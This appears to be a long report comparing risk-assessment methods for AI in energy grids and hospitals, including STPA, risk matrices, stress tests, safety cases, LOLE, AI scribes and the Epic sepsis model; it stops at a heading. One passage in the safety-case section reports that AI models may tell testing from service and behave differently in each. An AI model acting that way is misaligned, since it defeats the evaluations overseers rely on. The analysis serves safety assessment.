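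*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI and derives requirements by turning each hazard into its opposite. One requirement is that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the model in use. If the model becomes too capable for them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. An infrastructure operator could use the same requirement when a supplier updates its model. Engineers can also use STPA while still designing a system, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes for a tool that predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread.

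### Does STPA find more than older methods?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote.

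| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, partly because the groups spent longer on it. Per minute, it produced only about 10% more than FMEA. But the groups using STPA needed nearly all of the two hours allowed per task, so they might have found more with extra time. The first row gives each method's share of the total count, which doesn't show how many requirements mattered or how many all three methods missed. The students were also beginners, with about two hours of training in each method.

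Comparisons by experienced analysts mostly favour STPA as well. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues reworked an aircraft wheel-brake example from an aerospace guideline and found hazards that the guideline's process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. A contributor to a safety mailing list warned in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014) against generalising too far from that example. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a variant of FMEA but help analysts find more hazards.

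Two American defence projects provide the most direct comparison with a risk matrix. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* describes an official assessment of the Black Hawk helicopter that rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. STPA found realistic ways for this to happen, as well as unsafe scenarios in which no part failed. In the other project, a naval vessel went into service after officials ignored its STPA results, and it collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says the cause sounds like one of the scenarios in the analysis. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it is weaker than it sounds because a long list of scenarios will often contain something that resembles a later accident.

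None of these comparisons shows that STPA can replace the other methods. Analysts already combine the older methods. Of the 11 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* that used fault trees, nine also used FMEA. In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method*, two teams independently analysed the same autonomous ship design using different methods, and the paper recommends combining the methods.

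### Ranking hundreds of scenarios

STPA can produce many findings and has no built-in way to rank them. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied it to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. They identified 108 ways in which 21 control actions could be unsafe, and 595 causal scenarios. Hospital staff rated how interesting each scenario was, giving priority to those that existing checks didn't cover, that were specific to the new system or that were hard to prevent. The team then studied 61 scenarios in detail.

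Most of the remaining scenarios were not neglected dangers. Many already had a safeguard, because the team had deliberately ignored the hospital's existing checks when it wrote the list. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking reflects one department's recent experience, and another hospital couldn't rely on it.

If a team put a list this long through the five-by-five risk matrix used earlier, the 595 scenarios would share 14 possible scores, so at least 43 would have the same score. The team would also have to guess all the likelihoods it had so far avoided estimating.

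Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest ranking by severity as one alternative. On the hospital ward, this would separate few of the scenarios, since most of them can end in a death. Leveson proposes keeping severity but replacing likelihood with the strength of the potential safeguards. A simple version for the ward might look like this:

| Scenario | Safeguard | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI uses old measurements | The software automatically withholds the score | Strong |
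| Nobody acknowledges an alert | The alert goes to a second person, who has to respond | Medium |
| Nurses take silence as reassurance | Training reminds nurses to keep measuring | Weak |

The hospital would start with the last scenario, perhaps by adding automatic reminders when measurements are due. An inspector can check a safeguard today, unlike a likelihood. But a weak safeguard against something that happens once a century may matter less than a medium one against something that happens every night. Combining severity and safeguard strength in a grid also brings back range compression.

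The team can instead put its most serious scenarios into a quantitative model, as Touzet and colleagues recommend. Suppose 500 ward patients deteriorate each year. If 10% of them have out-of-date measurements at the time, and routine rounds miss 20% of those, then ten patients a year deteriorate unnoticed. The hospital can calculate the 10% from the time stamps in its records, but it would have had no reason to look at them if STPA hadn't revealed the scenario. The scenarios can help even a team that eventually wants probabilities, because they show which ones to estimate.

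### Cost and imagination

Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200–250 working hours for an analysis like theirs, compared with an afternoon for a risk matrix. The benefits may justify the extra work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time looking for threats to a service's reliability. The company estimated that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the engineers had done it at the start. A team can also begin with its worst losses and stop there if money runs out.

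*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. This could save a lot of time, since writing causal scenarios was one of the two slowest steps in the radiotherapy project. It could also lengthen the list that the staff have to sort.

The four kinds of unsafe action prompt analysts to notice problems they would otherwise miss, but only with the control actions they have drawn. Hagiwara and colleagues left data quality and errors in the algorithm out of their analysis, so they would not have looked for the problem of old measurements. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that standard STPA identified only some of the hazards that an extended version did, which also covers how developers build the model. The extended version was more complex and took longer.

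### Bow-tie diagrams

Hospital managers are unlikely to read hundreds of scenarios, but a bow-tie diagram fits on one page. Touzet and colleagues describe it as a fault tree and an event tree joined at a critical event, with the safeguards drawn in. On the ward, the critical event could be "a patient deteriorates unnoticed". The left side shows causes, such as old measurements and misdirected alerts, each with the safeguards that should stop it. The right side shows consequences, such as a late transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, and the safeguards that could still limit the harm, such as an emergency team.

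The bow-tie diagram makes it easy to spot a cause with only one safeguard, or none. Its main weakness is that safeguards look independent even when they aren't. If the same wireless network carries the alerts and the calls to the emergency team, one fault removes a safeguard on each side. Leveson also counts bow-ties among the older tools that rest on an incomplete view of how accidents happen. It is hard to draw a loop in a diagram that runs from left to right, such as the one in which silence leads to fewer measurements, which lead to more silence.

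### Seventy-two hours without a supplier

A stress test can assess whether a hospital could cope with an AI supplier outage without anyone rating how likely the outage is. The team assumes that the outage has happened and will last 72 hours, then works out whether the hospital can keep patients safe by a standard set beforehand. A risk matrix might rate the same outage 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, but the resulting score of 6 doesn't show whether the hospital could cope. Regulators used stress tests on banks after the 2008 financial crisis and on European nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident.

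Suppose the hospital has 400 ward patients, and its standard requires nurses to score every patient by hand every four hours while the AI is down. That makes 2,400 scores a day. At three minutes each, they take 120 hours of nursing time. Nurses on duty can spare 70 hours a day, and extra staff can add 50 hours on the first day only.

| | Hours needed | Hours available | Scores completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
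| Day 1 | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Day 2 | 120 | 70 | 58% |
| Day 3 | 120 | 70 | 58% |

The hospital fails the test after 24 hours. If doctors agreed that nurses could score the 300 most stable patients every 12 hours instead, the work would take 60 hours a day and the hospital would pass. The team should also assume that everything else from the same supplier has stopped. If the triage tool goes down too, the emergency department may need some of the same nurses.

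A stress test still depends partly on likelihood, because a team that chooses a 72-hour outage over a 72-day one has judged which is plausible enough to prepare for. The team can partly avoid this choice by asking how long the hospital would last, which is 24 hours here. But whether to pay for a longer reserve depends on how often long outages happen. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they looked at, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine pass-or-fail requirements with probability estimates.

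### Building and attacking a safety case

A hospital with a list of requirements and a stress-test result still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, the hospital writes down its reasoning for that decision. The main claim might be that the alert system is safe enough for adult surgical wards where nurses measure every patient every four hours. The hospital divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with its own evidence. Reviewers then look for reasons to reject these claims.

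| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team has found the important hazards | STPA records | Nobody from the night shift took part |
| The model recognises deterioration | Results from 10,000 past hospital stays | The patients came from a hospital that measures more often |
| Old measurements never produce a reassuring score | 500 tests with delayed data | The supplier has since updated the software |
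| The wards can cope without the AI | A 72-hour stress test | The test assumed summer patient numbers |

Some doubts concern the evidence. The 500 tests, for example, may no longer apply to the updated software. Other doubts concern whether the evidence supports the claim. The 10,000 results may be accurate but still be a poor guide to a hospital that measures less often. A reviewer can also challenge a claim directly, for instance by finding a case in which old measurements did produce a reassuring score. The hospital can respond by collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. If it can do neither, it has to record the doubt and decide whether to use the system anyway.

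A general-purpose AI model may behave differently in service than in testing because, unlike other equipment, it may be able to tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common. This matters for a hospital that relies on a language model, but much less for one that uses a small model that receives only pulse and blood-pressure readings.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which can bias their work. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leveson recounts the accident report's conclusion that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. A hospital can reduce this bias by paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in the case.

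*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that nobody can have high confidence in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases aren't designed to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is, and that risk models should supply this information. On the ward, the estimate of ten unnoticed patients a year would be evidence in the safety case, and the hospital would have to say whether "safe enough" allows for ten.

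## Which methods suit AI in energy systems?

Electricity companies use AI mainly to forecast supply and demand, find faults and advise staff. They seldom let it control equipment by itself. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes working systems and trials.

| Use | Who | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting transformer failures and rerouting power | Entergy Louisiana | In service |
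| Detecting wildfires early | Austin Energy | In service since 2024 |
| Sorting through outage reports | CAISO, California's grid operator | Pilot |
| Controlling the grid with AI trained by trial and error | Researchers | Mostly studies |

The Entergy system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. Other grid operators describe their work more tentatively. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, called its AI projects explorations. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists many applications and suggests AI can help control-room staff respond faster. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) presents a national laboratory's AI tool for interpreting alarms.

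The energy industry already assesses the risk of large failures without a matrix. Grid operators use the N-1 rule and loss-of-load expectation, and nuclear engineers use core damage frequency. All three can include AI faults, but each misses some of the risk when many assets depend on one model.

### The N-1 rule

The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one of its N elements, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers simulate each loss in turn and check that nothing else overloads and that voltage and frequency stay within limits. They don't need to know how likely each loss is.

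Suppose a grid's largest generator produces 1,200 megawatts (MW), so the operator keeps 1,200 MW in reserve. An AI model controls a 50 MW battery. If the battery shuts down while discharging at full power, the grid loses 50 MW. A wrong command could switch the battery from full discharge to full charge, creating a 100 MW shortfall by removing 50 MW of supply and adding 50 MW of demand. The reserve easily covers either case.

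Suppose 40 such batteries use the same model, and a faulty update makes it switch them all at once. The change is 4,000 MW, more than three times the reserve. The grid still passes the N-1 test for every battery, because engineers test them one at a time. Engineers can't simulate every possible group of 40, but they can test the failure of the shared model as a single event. Planners already do something similar for two lines on the same towers, since one falling tower can take out both. To do this for AI, the grid operator needs to know which model controls which batteries, but the batteries may belong to many companies.

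Forecast errors can use up the reserve before any equipment fails. If an AI model underestimates demand by 900 MW and the operator has no time to start another plant, only 300 MW of reserve remains. Losing the largest generator would then leave the grid 900 MW short.

Many machines acting together can disturb a grid, and data centres have already done so. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes an event in which voltage and frequency rose after large computing loads cut their demand, and operators had to step in. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, issued the alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* on 4 May 2026, requiring companies to address such loads. The alert concerns AI's electricity use rather than its use in control rooms, but a shared control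 model could cause the same kind of sudden imbalance.

### Loss-of-load expectation

Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the average number of days a year on which a grid has too little generating capacity to meet demand. Many North American planners aim for 0.1, or one day in ten years. They simulate many years of weather and breakdowns and count the days with a shortage.

This simulation can include AI faults as plant breakdowns. Suppose a small grid has 20 power plants of 100 MW, each out of service 5% of the time. Demand reaches 1,600 MW on 40 days a year, so on those days the grid runs short if five or more plants are out. All the plants then adopt the same AI control software. Each plant is still out 5% of the time, but 2% of its outages now come from a shared fault that stops every plant (a beta factor of 2%). Each shortage lasts four hours.

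| | Independent outages | 2% shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOLE (days per year) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Undelivered electricity (megawatt-hours per year) | 47 | 299 |

Loss of load expectation (LOLE) rises by only about 30%, because a day that is 100 MW short counts the same as a total blackout. The amount of undelivered electricity rises more than sixfold. Planners who rely on shared AI software should therefore calculate both measures.

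LOLE also tends to miss forecast errors. The simulations usually assume that every working plant is available when needed, but a bad forecast the day before can leave a working plant switched off.

### Core damage frequency

Core damage frequency is how often engineers expect an accident to damage a reactor's fuel. They calculate it with event trees and fault trees. The US benchmark is once in 10,000 years of operation.

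Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling once in ten years, and each of two independent pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed. The failure of both pumps then contributes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year to the expected frequency of core damage. If an AI tool that schedules maintenance wrongly postpones work on both pumps and doubles each one's chance of failure, the contribution rises to 0.00004 a year, even though the AI never controlled the reactor. This increase of 0.00003 a year is three times the largest that US regulators would normally consider for a plant change.

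The calculation is simple, but the doubling is a guess, and engineers have little evidence of how often an AI scheduler postpones the wrong job.

### Blackouts have no typical size

Blackout records give much better evidence about severity. Researchers describe the largest events with a power law, in which the probability of a blackout larger than x is proportional to x^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

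In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed blackout reports from 1984 to 2006. Out of 1,000 blackouts in the western grid, they expect 243 to exceed 1,000 MW, 45 to exceed 5,000 MW and 18 to exceed 10,000 MW. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) studied local outages at five US utilities over 6 to 17 years.

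| Data | Measure | Exponent α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North American grids | Power lost | 0.82–1.16 |
| North American grids | Customers cut off | 0.82–0.92 |
| Five US utilities | Cost to customers | 0.73–1.47 |

Outage sizes are heavy-tailed in other countries too. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists exponents of 1.6 to 1.8 for New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden. These are probably density exponents, which are one higher than those in the table, so the comparable range would be 0.6 to 0.8. However, the power law describes only the largest events. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), it fitted only 15% of failures when their size was measured by undelivered energy.

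In a matrix with tenfold severity bands, the exponent determines how much of the expected loss falls in each band. Moving up one band multiplies the number of events by 10^−α and their average size by 10, so it multiplies the expected loss by 10^(1−α). The next table shows the results for four bands, the lowest of which starts where the power law begins.

| Exponent α | Events in the lowest band | Expected loss in the lowest band |
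| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 81% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 90% | 25% |
| 1.47 | 97% | 67% |

An assessor who chooses the band containing most events would miss 92% of the expected loss at the utility with the heaviest tail, but only 33% at the one with the lightest. The earlier example of an AI failure with Pareto losses used an exponent of 1.5, which gives a lighter tail than any of these utilities has.

Large blackouts also appear to carry most of the risk in the western grid's records. Carreras and colleagues estimate that blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times as much risk as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. That figure assumes larger blackouts last longer, but Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant correlation between size and duration. If cost depends only on the power lost, the ratio falls to a little under three.

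Using the average loss instead of a category would not solve the problem. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) calculated how many large events each utility would need to estimate the average with a standard error of 10%. With a power-law tail capped at the largest possible blackout, the utilities would need 18,000 to 370,000 events, or roughly 450 to 5,000 years of records. With a lighter-tailed fit, the most urban utility would need only about 20 years. Expected shortfall has the same weakness because it is also an average. Estimating the slope of the tail takes only 200 large events, which these utilities collect in one and a half to five years. A utility can use that slope to estimate the chance of exceeding several sizes of loss, as on a loss exceedance curve.

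The tail of the outage size distribution may also be heavier when AI is most likely to fail. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) reports an exponent of 1.22 for US outages in the peak summer months and 1.74 in the off-peak winter months. With those exponents, a summer outage is about 11 times as likely as a winter one to reach 100 times the minimum size. A heatwave outside a model's training data could therefore make both a bad forecast and a large blackout more likely.

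### What CISA and its partners recommend

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary and applies to all critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI, decide whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

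The agencies define AI risk by the probability and magnitude of harm, but give no scale or formula for rating it. They concentrate on limiting what an AI failure can do:

- Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it.
- They should set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.
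- Large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

CISA also warns that AI can tie actions more closely together and so make cascading failures more likely. An inventory of AI components would help an operator find the shared models that N-1 testing misses.

The advice on assessing risk is weaker. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies set targets for cutting downtime and costs, but the only risk they list is replacing equipment too early. They give no probability for that and leave out the more dangerous error, in which the model misses a failing generator.

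Elsewhere, CISA recommends comparing false alarms with the base rate of real faults, and doing so would improve the example. Suppose a company checks 200 generators every month and two fail each year. A model that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of the other checks would give about 1.8 correct warnings and 120 false ones a year. Only one warning in 68 would be real, so staff might soon ignore them all.

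### Few failures to count

There is little public evidence from which to estimate how often AI fails in grid or plant operation. Entergy's count of 536 prevented outages measures benefit, but doesn't show how many failing transformers the model missed. US companies must report disturbances that cut off more than 300 MW or 50,000 customers, so most AI errors would be too small to appear in official blackout records. Hines and colleagues sorted the reports by causes such as storms, equipment failure and operator error, so a blackout that began with bad AI advice could easily count as operator error.

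Before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the conventional alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working. The staff didn't know this and took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. An AI alarm tool could also fail silently and mislead operators in the same way.

A short list of known failures doesn't justify a low likelihood rating. Suppose 50 grid operators have each used a model for two years, and none has reported a serious failure. The 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper bound of 3% per operator per year, which is in row 4 of the five-by-five matrix. If operators report only half of such failures, the bound doubles to 6%. For many AI tools, outsiders can't calculate a bound because they don't know how long operators have used the tools or what share of failures operators report.

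### Matching methods to failures

A quantitative model works best for forecast error because the operator can compare each day's forecast with actual demand. The operator can start with an event tree like the one for the cold-weather shortage, then use loss of load expectation (LOLE) to estimate how forecast errors affect shortages over many years. The LOLE simulation must include cases where a bad forecast leaves plants switched off. The operator needs forecast errors sorted by weather and model version, tests on past extreme days, and records of how much reserve was available.

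STPA is a better starting point for wrong control actions, since operators seldom know how often they occur. Engineers can use it to identify dangerous commands, then simulate the worst case of each, including a battery switching from discharge to charge. They need to know which commands the AI can give, which limits separate equipment enforces, and how long staff have to intervene. In a nuclear plant, engineers can also work backwards from the permitted risk. In the pump example, each pump's chance of failure could rise by about 41% before the sequence added more than 0.00001 a year to the risk. The plant could use that increase as a limit when checking the AI's maintenance schedules, even without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes.

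The most useful method for assessing the simultaneous failure of a shared model is a stress test that treats the model as one element under the N-1 rule. It requires an inventory of what each model controls, the largest change each asset can make, and the time needed to return to manual control. Engineers need a beta factor only if they also want to estimate how often the failure will happen or how much to spend on preventing it. Engineers can also use the test to set a design limit. With 1,200 MW in reserve, no model should be able to switch more than 600 MW of batteries, which is 12 of the 40 in the example. The grid would then need at least four models that fail independently. Since models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, a fixed limit on how fast each battery can change its output may be safer.

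## Which methods suit AI in health care?

A hospital whose AI tool writes thousands of notes a month will probably see errors in the first week, while a grid operator may wait years for one serious AI failure to study. The hospital can therefore measure how often errors happen instead of guessing, but health-care safety standards still rely heavily on the risk matrix.

### The matrix in health-care standards

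England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, including AI. DCB0129 applies to suppliers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, as the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. Safety teams typically rate each hazard on a five-by-five matrix like the one in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*. On that matrix, severity depends partly on how many patients a hazard affects, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". The matrix gives each hazard a risk level from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable).

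NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, partly because of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 focus groups held in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory standards but found gaps, including in AI governance. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the 2018 versions. Health organisations only have to "have regard to" those versions, but recent changes in the law allow future ones to bind hospitals and IT suppliers.

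Medical device manufacturers use ISO 14971, an international standard that lets each company set its own scales for probability and severity. Its guidance splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that this situation then harms someone. In 2023, British and American standards bodies published BS/AAMI 34971, which gives guidance on machine learning. It keeps the same process but adds hazards to look for, such as biased training data and staff who trust the software too much.

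### Rating an invented detail in a clinical note

AI note-taking tools, or "AI scribes", listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes. The doctors checked 356 drafts and found invented information in 41 (11.5%). They judged that the invention in nine drafts (2.5%) could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

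At that rate, a year of such notes would contain about 1,140 serious inventions. Suppose doctors correct 99% of these, and 1% of the uncorrected ones harm a patient. The table rates this hazard on the Northern Ireland health service's matrix (Business Services Organisation, 2026), which multiplies a severity rank by a likelihood rank, each from 1 to 5. Severity is "major" (4) throughout, and a team could reasonably choose any of the likelihood ranks shown.

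| What the team counts | Frequency | Likelihood | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious inventions per draft | 2.5% | Unlikely (2) | 8 |
| Serious inventions left in final notes | 11 a year | Almost certain (5) | 20 |
| Patients harmed | Once in nine years | Rare (1) | 4 |

ISO 14971's two-part probability helps here because it makes the team specify which of these it means. It also shows that the 99% figure most needs checking. That figure is probably too optimistic, because doctors in the pilot left 15% of notes unedited. If those notes contained serious inventions as often as the others, about 170 a year would reach patients' records. The real number may be lower, since doctors had less reason to edit good drafts.

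The formula used to combine likelihood and severity ranks can also change which risk ranks higher. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) lists three formulas: the average of the ranks, their product, and likelihood times severity squared. Under the first two, a common, minor omission with likelihood 5 and severity 2 outranks an invention with likelihood 2 and severity 4. The third reverses the order, giving the omission 20 and the invention 32.

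### Error rates depend on what researchers count

In the Davis drafts, 5.3% contained at least one serious error of any type. The doctors were volunteers rating notes from their own clinics, so another hospital might get a different figure. The pilot dates from mid-2024, and newer tools may do better.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of AI-written medical summaries in which the reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because some studies count only false statements and others include omissions, as *Beyond human ears* points out. An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per detail or per patient history. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe that also used video got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, or about 2%. If each history had 20 details and the errors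 were independent, about a third of the histories would contain a mistake.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it with data collected from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

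*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone, as one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

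Suppose a hospital had expected the model to miss 20% of sepsis cases. On the NHS scale, that likelihood is "low", meaning it could happen but usually won't. The model missed 67% at Michigan, which is "high", meaning it is expected in most cases. The hospital could have filled in its matrix correctly and still been two categories out, because its evidence came from other hospitals' patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune with their own past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health-care organisations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

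| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but its performance still depended heavily on the hospital. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. That figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model would have caught only about 42%.

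### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give a rough view of failures across many products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up recalls of 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the FDA's usual route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people.

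*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The difference is suggestive, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the study's adjusted estimates are very uncertain. Among the recalled devices, the most commonly reported problem was how people used them (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong output (10). A hospital that assesses only the algorithm would therefore miss a common source of problems.

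A hospital can't use a recall rate as a likelihood of harm because the rate counts products, not patients. Lee and colleagues note that it also leaves out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. Evidence of benefit is even thinner, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports in its title.

### Silent trials and staged rollout

In a silent trial, an AI model analyses current patients' data, but the staff treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from its original data. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, the AUC fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

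The new patients were younger and more of them had obstructed right kidneys, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. Few assessors would have thought to list a different file format as a hazard, but the trial exposed the problem before it could affect any infant's care.

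A silent trial can also supply the figures for a matrix. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran its chest X-ray AI silently and used the findings to prepare its DCB0160 safety case. But hospitals have little guidance on running these trials, and practice varies widely, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

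A silent trial can't show whether nurses will ignore the alerts or rely on them too much. To find out, the hospital needs a staged rollout, which might start with one ward out of ten, add three a month later, and then add the rest. If the alerts overwhelm nurses in the first ward, the other nine are unaffected and provide a comparison. The hospital should decide beforehand what results would justify each expansion, because stopping gets harder once staff depend on the tool. For this reason, Wong and colleagues couldn't test both versions of the sepsis model silently.

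### Is an alert worth its false alarms?

A hazard matrix would list "model misses sepsis" and "false alarms distract staff" in separate rows. Lowering the alert threshold reduces the first risk but increases the second, and the matrix doesn't show whether the change is worthwhile. Net-benefit analysis puts both on one scale:

net benefit = (true alerts − w × false alerts) ÷ number of patients

Here w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a case. Clinicians can set w by choosing the lowest risk at which they would want to examine a patient. If that risk is 10%, they accept nine false alarms for each real case, so w is 1/9.

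In the 2021 Michigan data, the first sepsis model gave 843 true alerts and 6,128 false ones. With w at 1/9, each false alert counts one-ninth as much as a true one, so the net benefit is (843 − 681) ÷ 38,455, or 4.2 per 1,000 stays. This is equivalent to catching 4.2 cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. The table compares the model with examining every patient for sepsis. Using no alerts has a net benefit of zero.

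| False alarms accepted per case | Net benefit of the model, per 1,000 stays | Net benefit of examining everyone, per 1,000 stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 |
| 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The model was the best of the three options only for a hospital willing to accept between about 7 and 17 false alarms per case. Even this is generous, because it assumes that staff would have missed every case without an alert. Only 183 of the 843 true alerts were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics on time. If only those count as benefits, the result for a hospital willing to accept nine false alarms per case drops from 4.2 to −12.9, and that hospital would be better off without the model.

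At the thresholds in the table of four health systems, the second version of the model produces about three false alarms per case at Oregon and Emory, four at MetroHealth and seven at Michigan. If the limit were five, the model would be acceptable at three of the four sites. These figures count each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about six false alarms per case at another site when it counted this way, but about 24 when it counted every prediction. A hospital should use whichever count matches how often its staff will be interrupted.

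### Monitoring with a stopping rule

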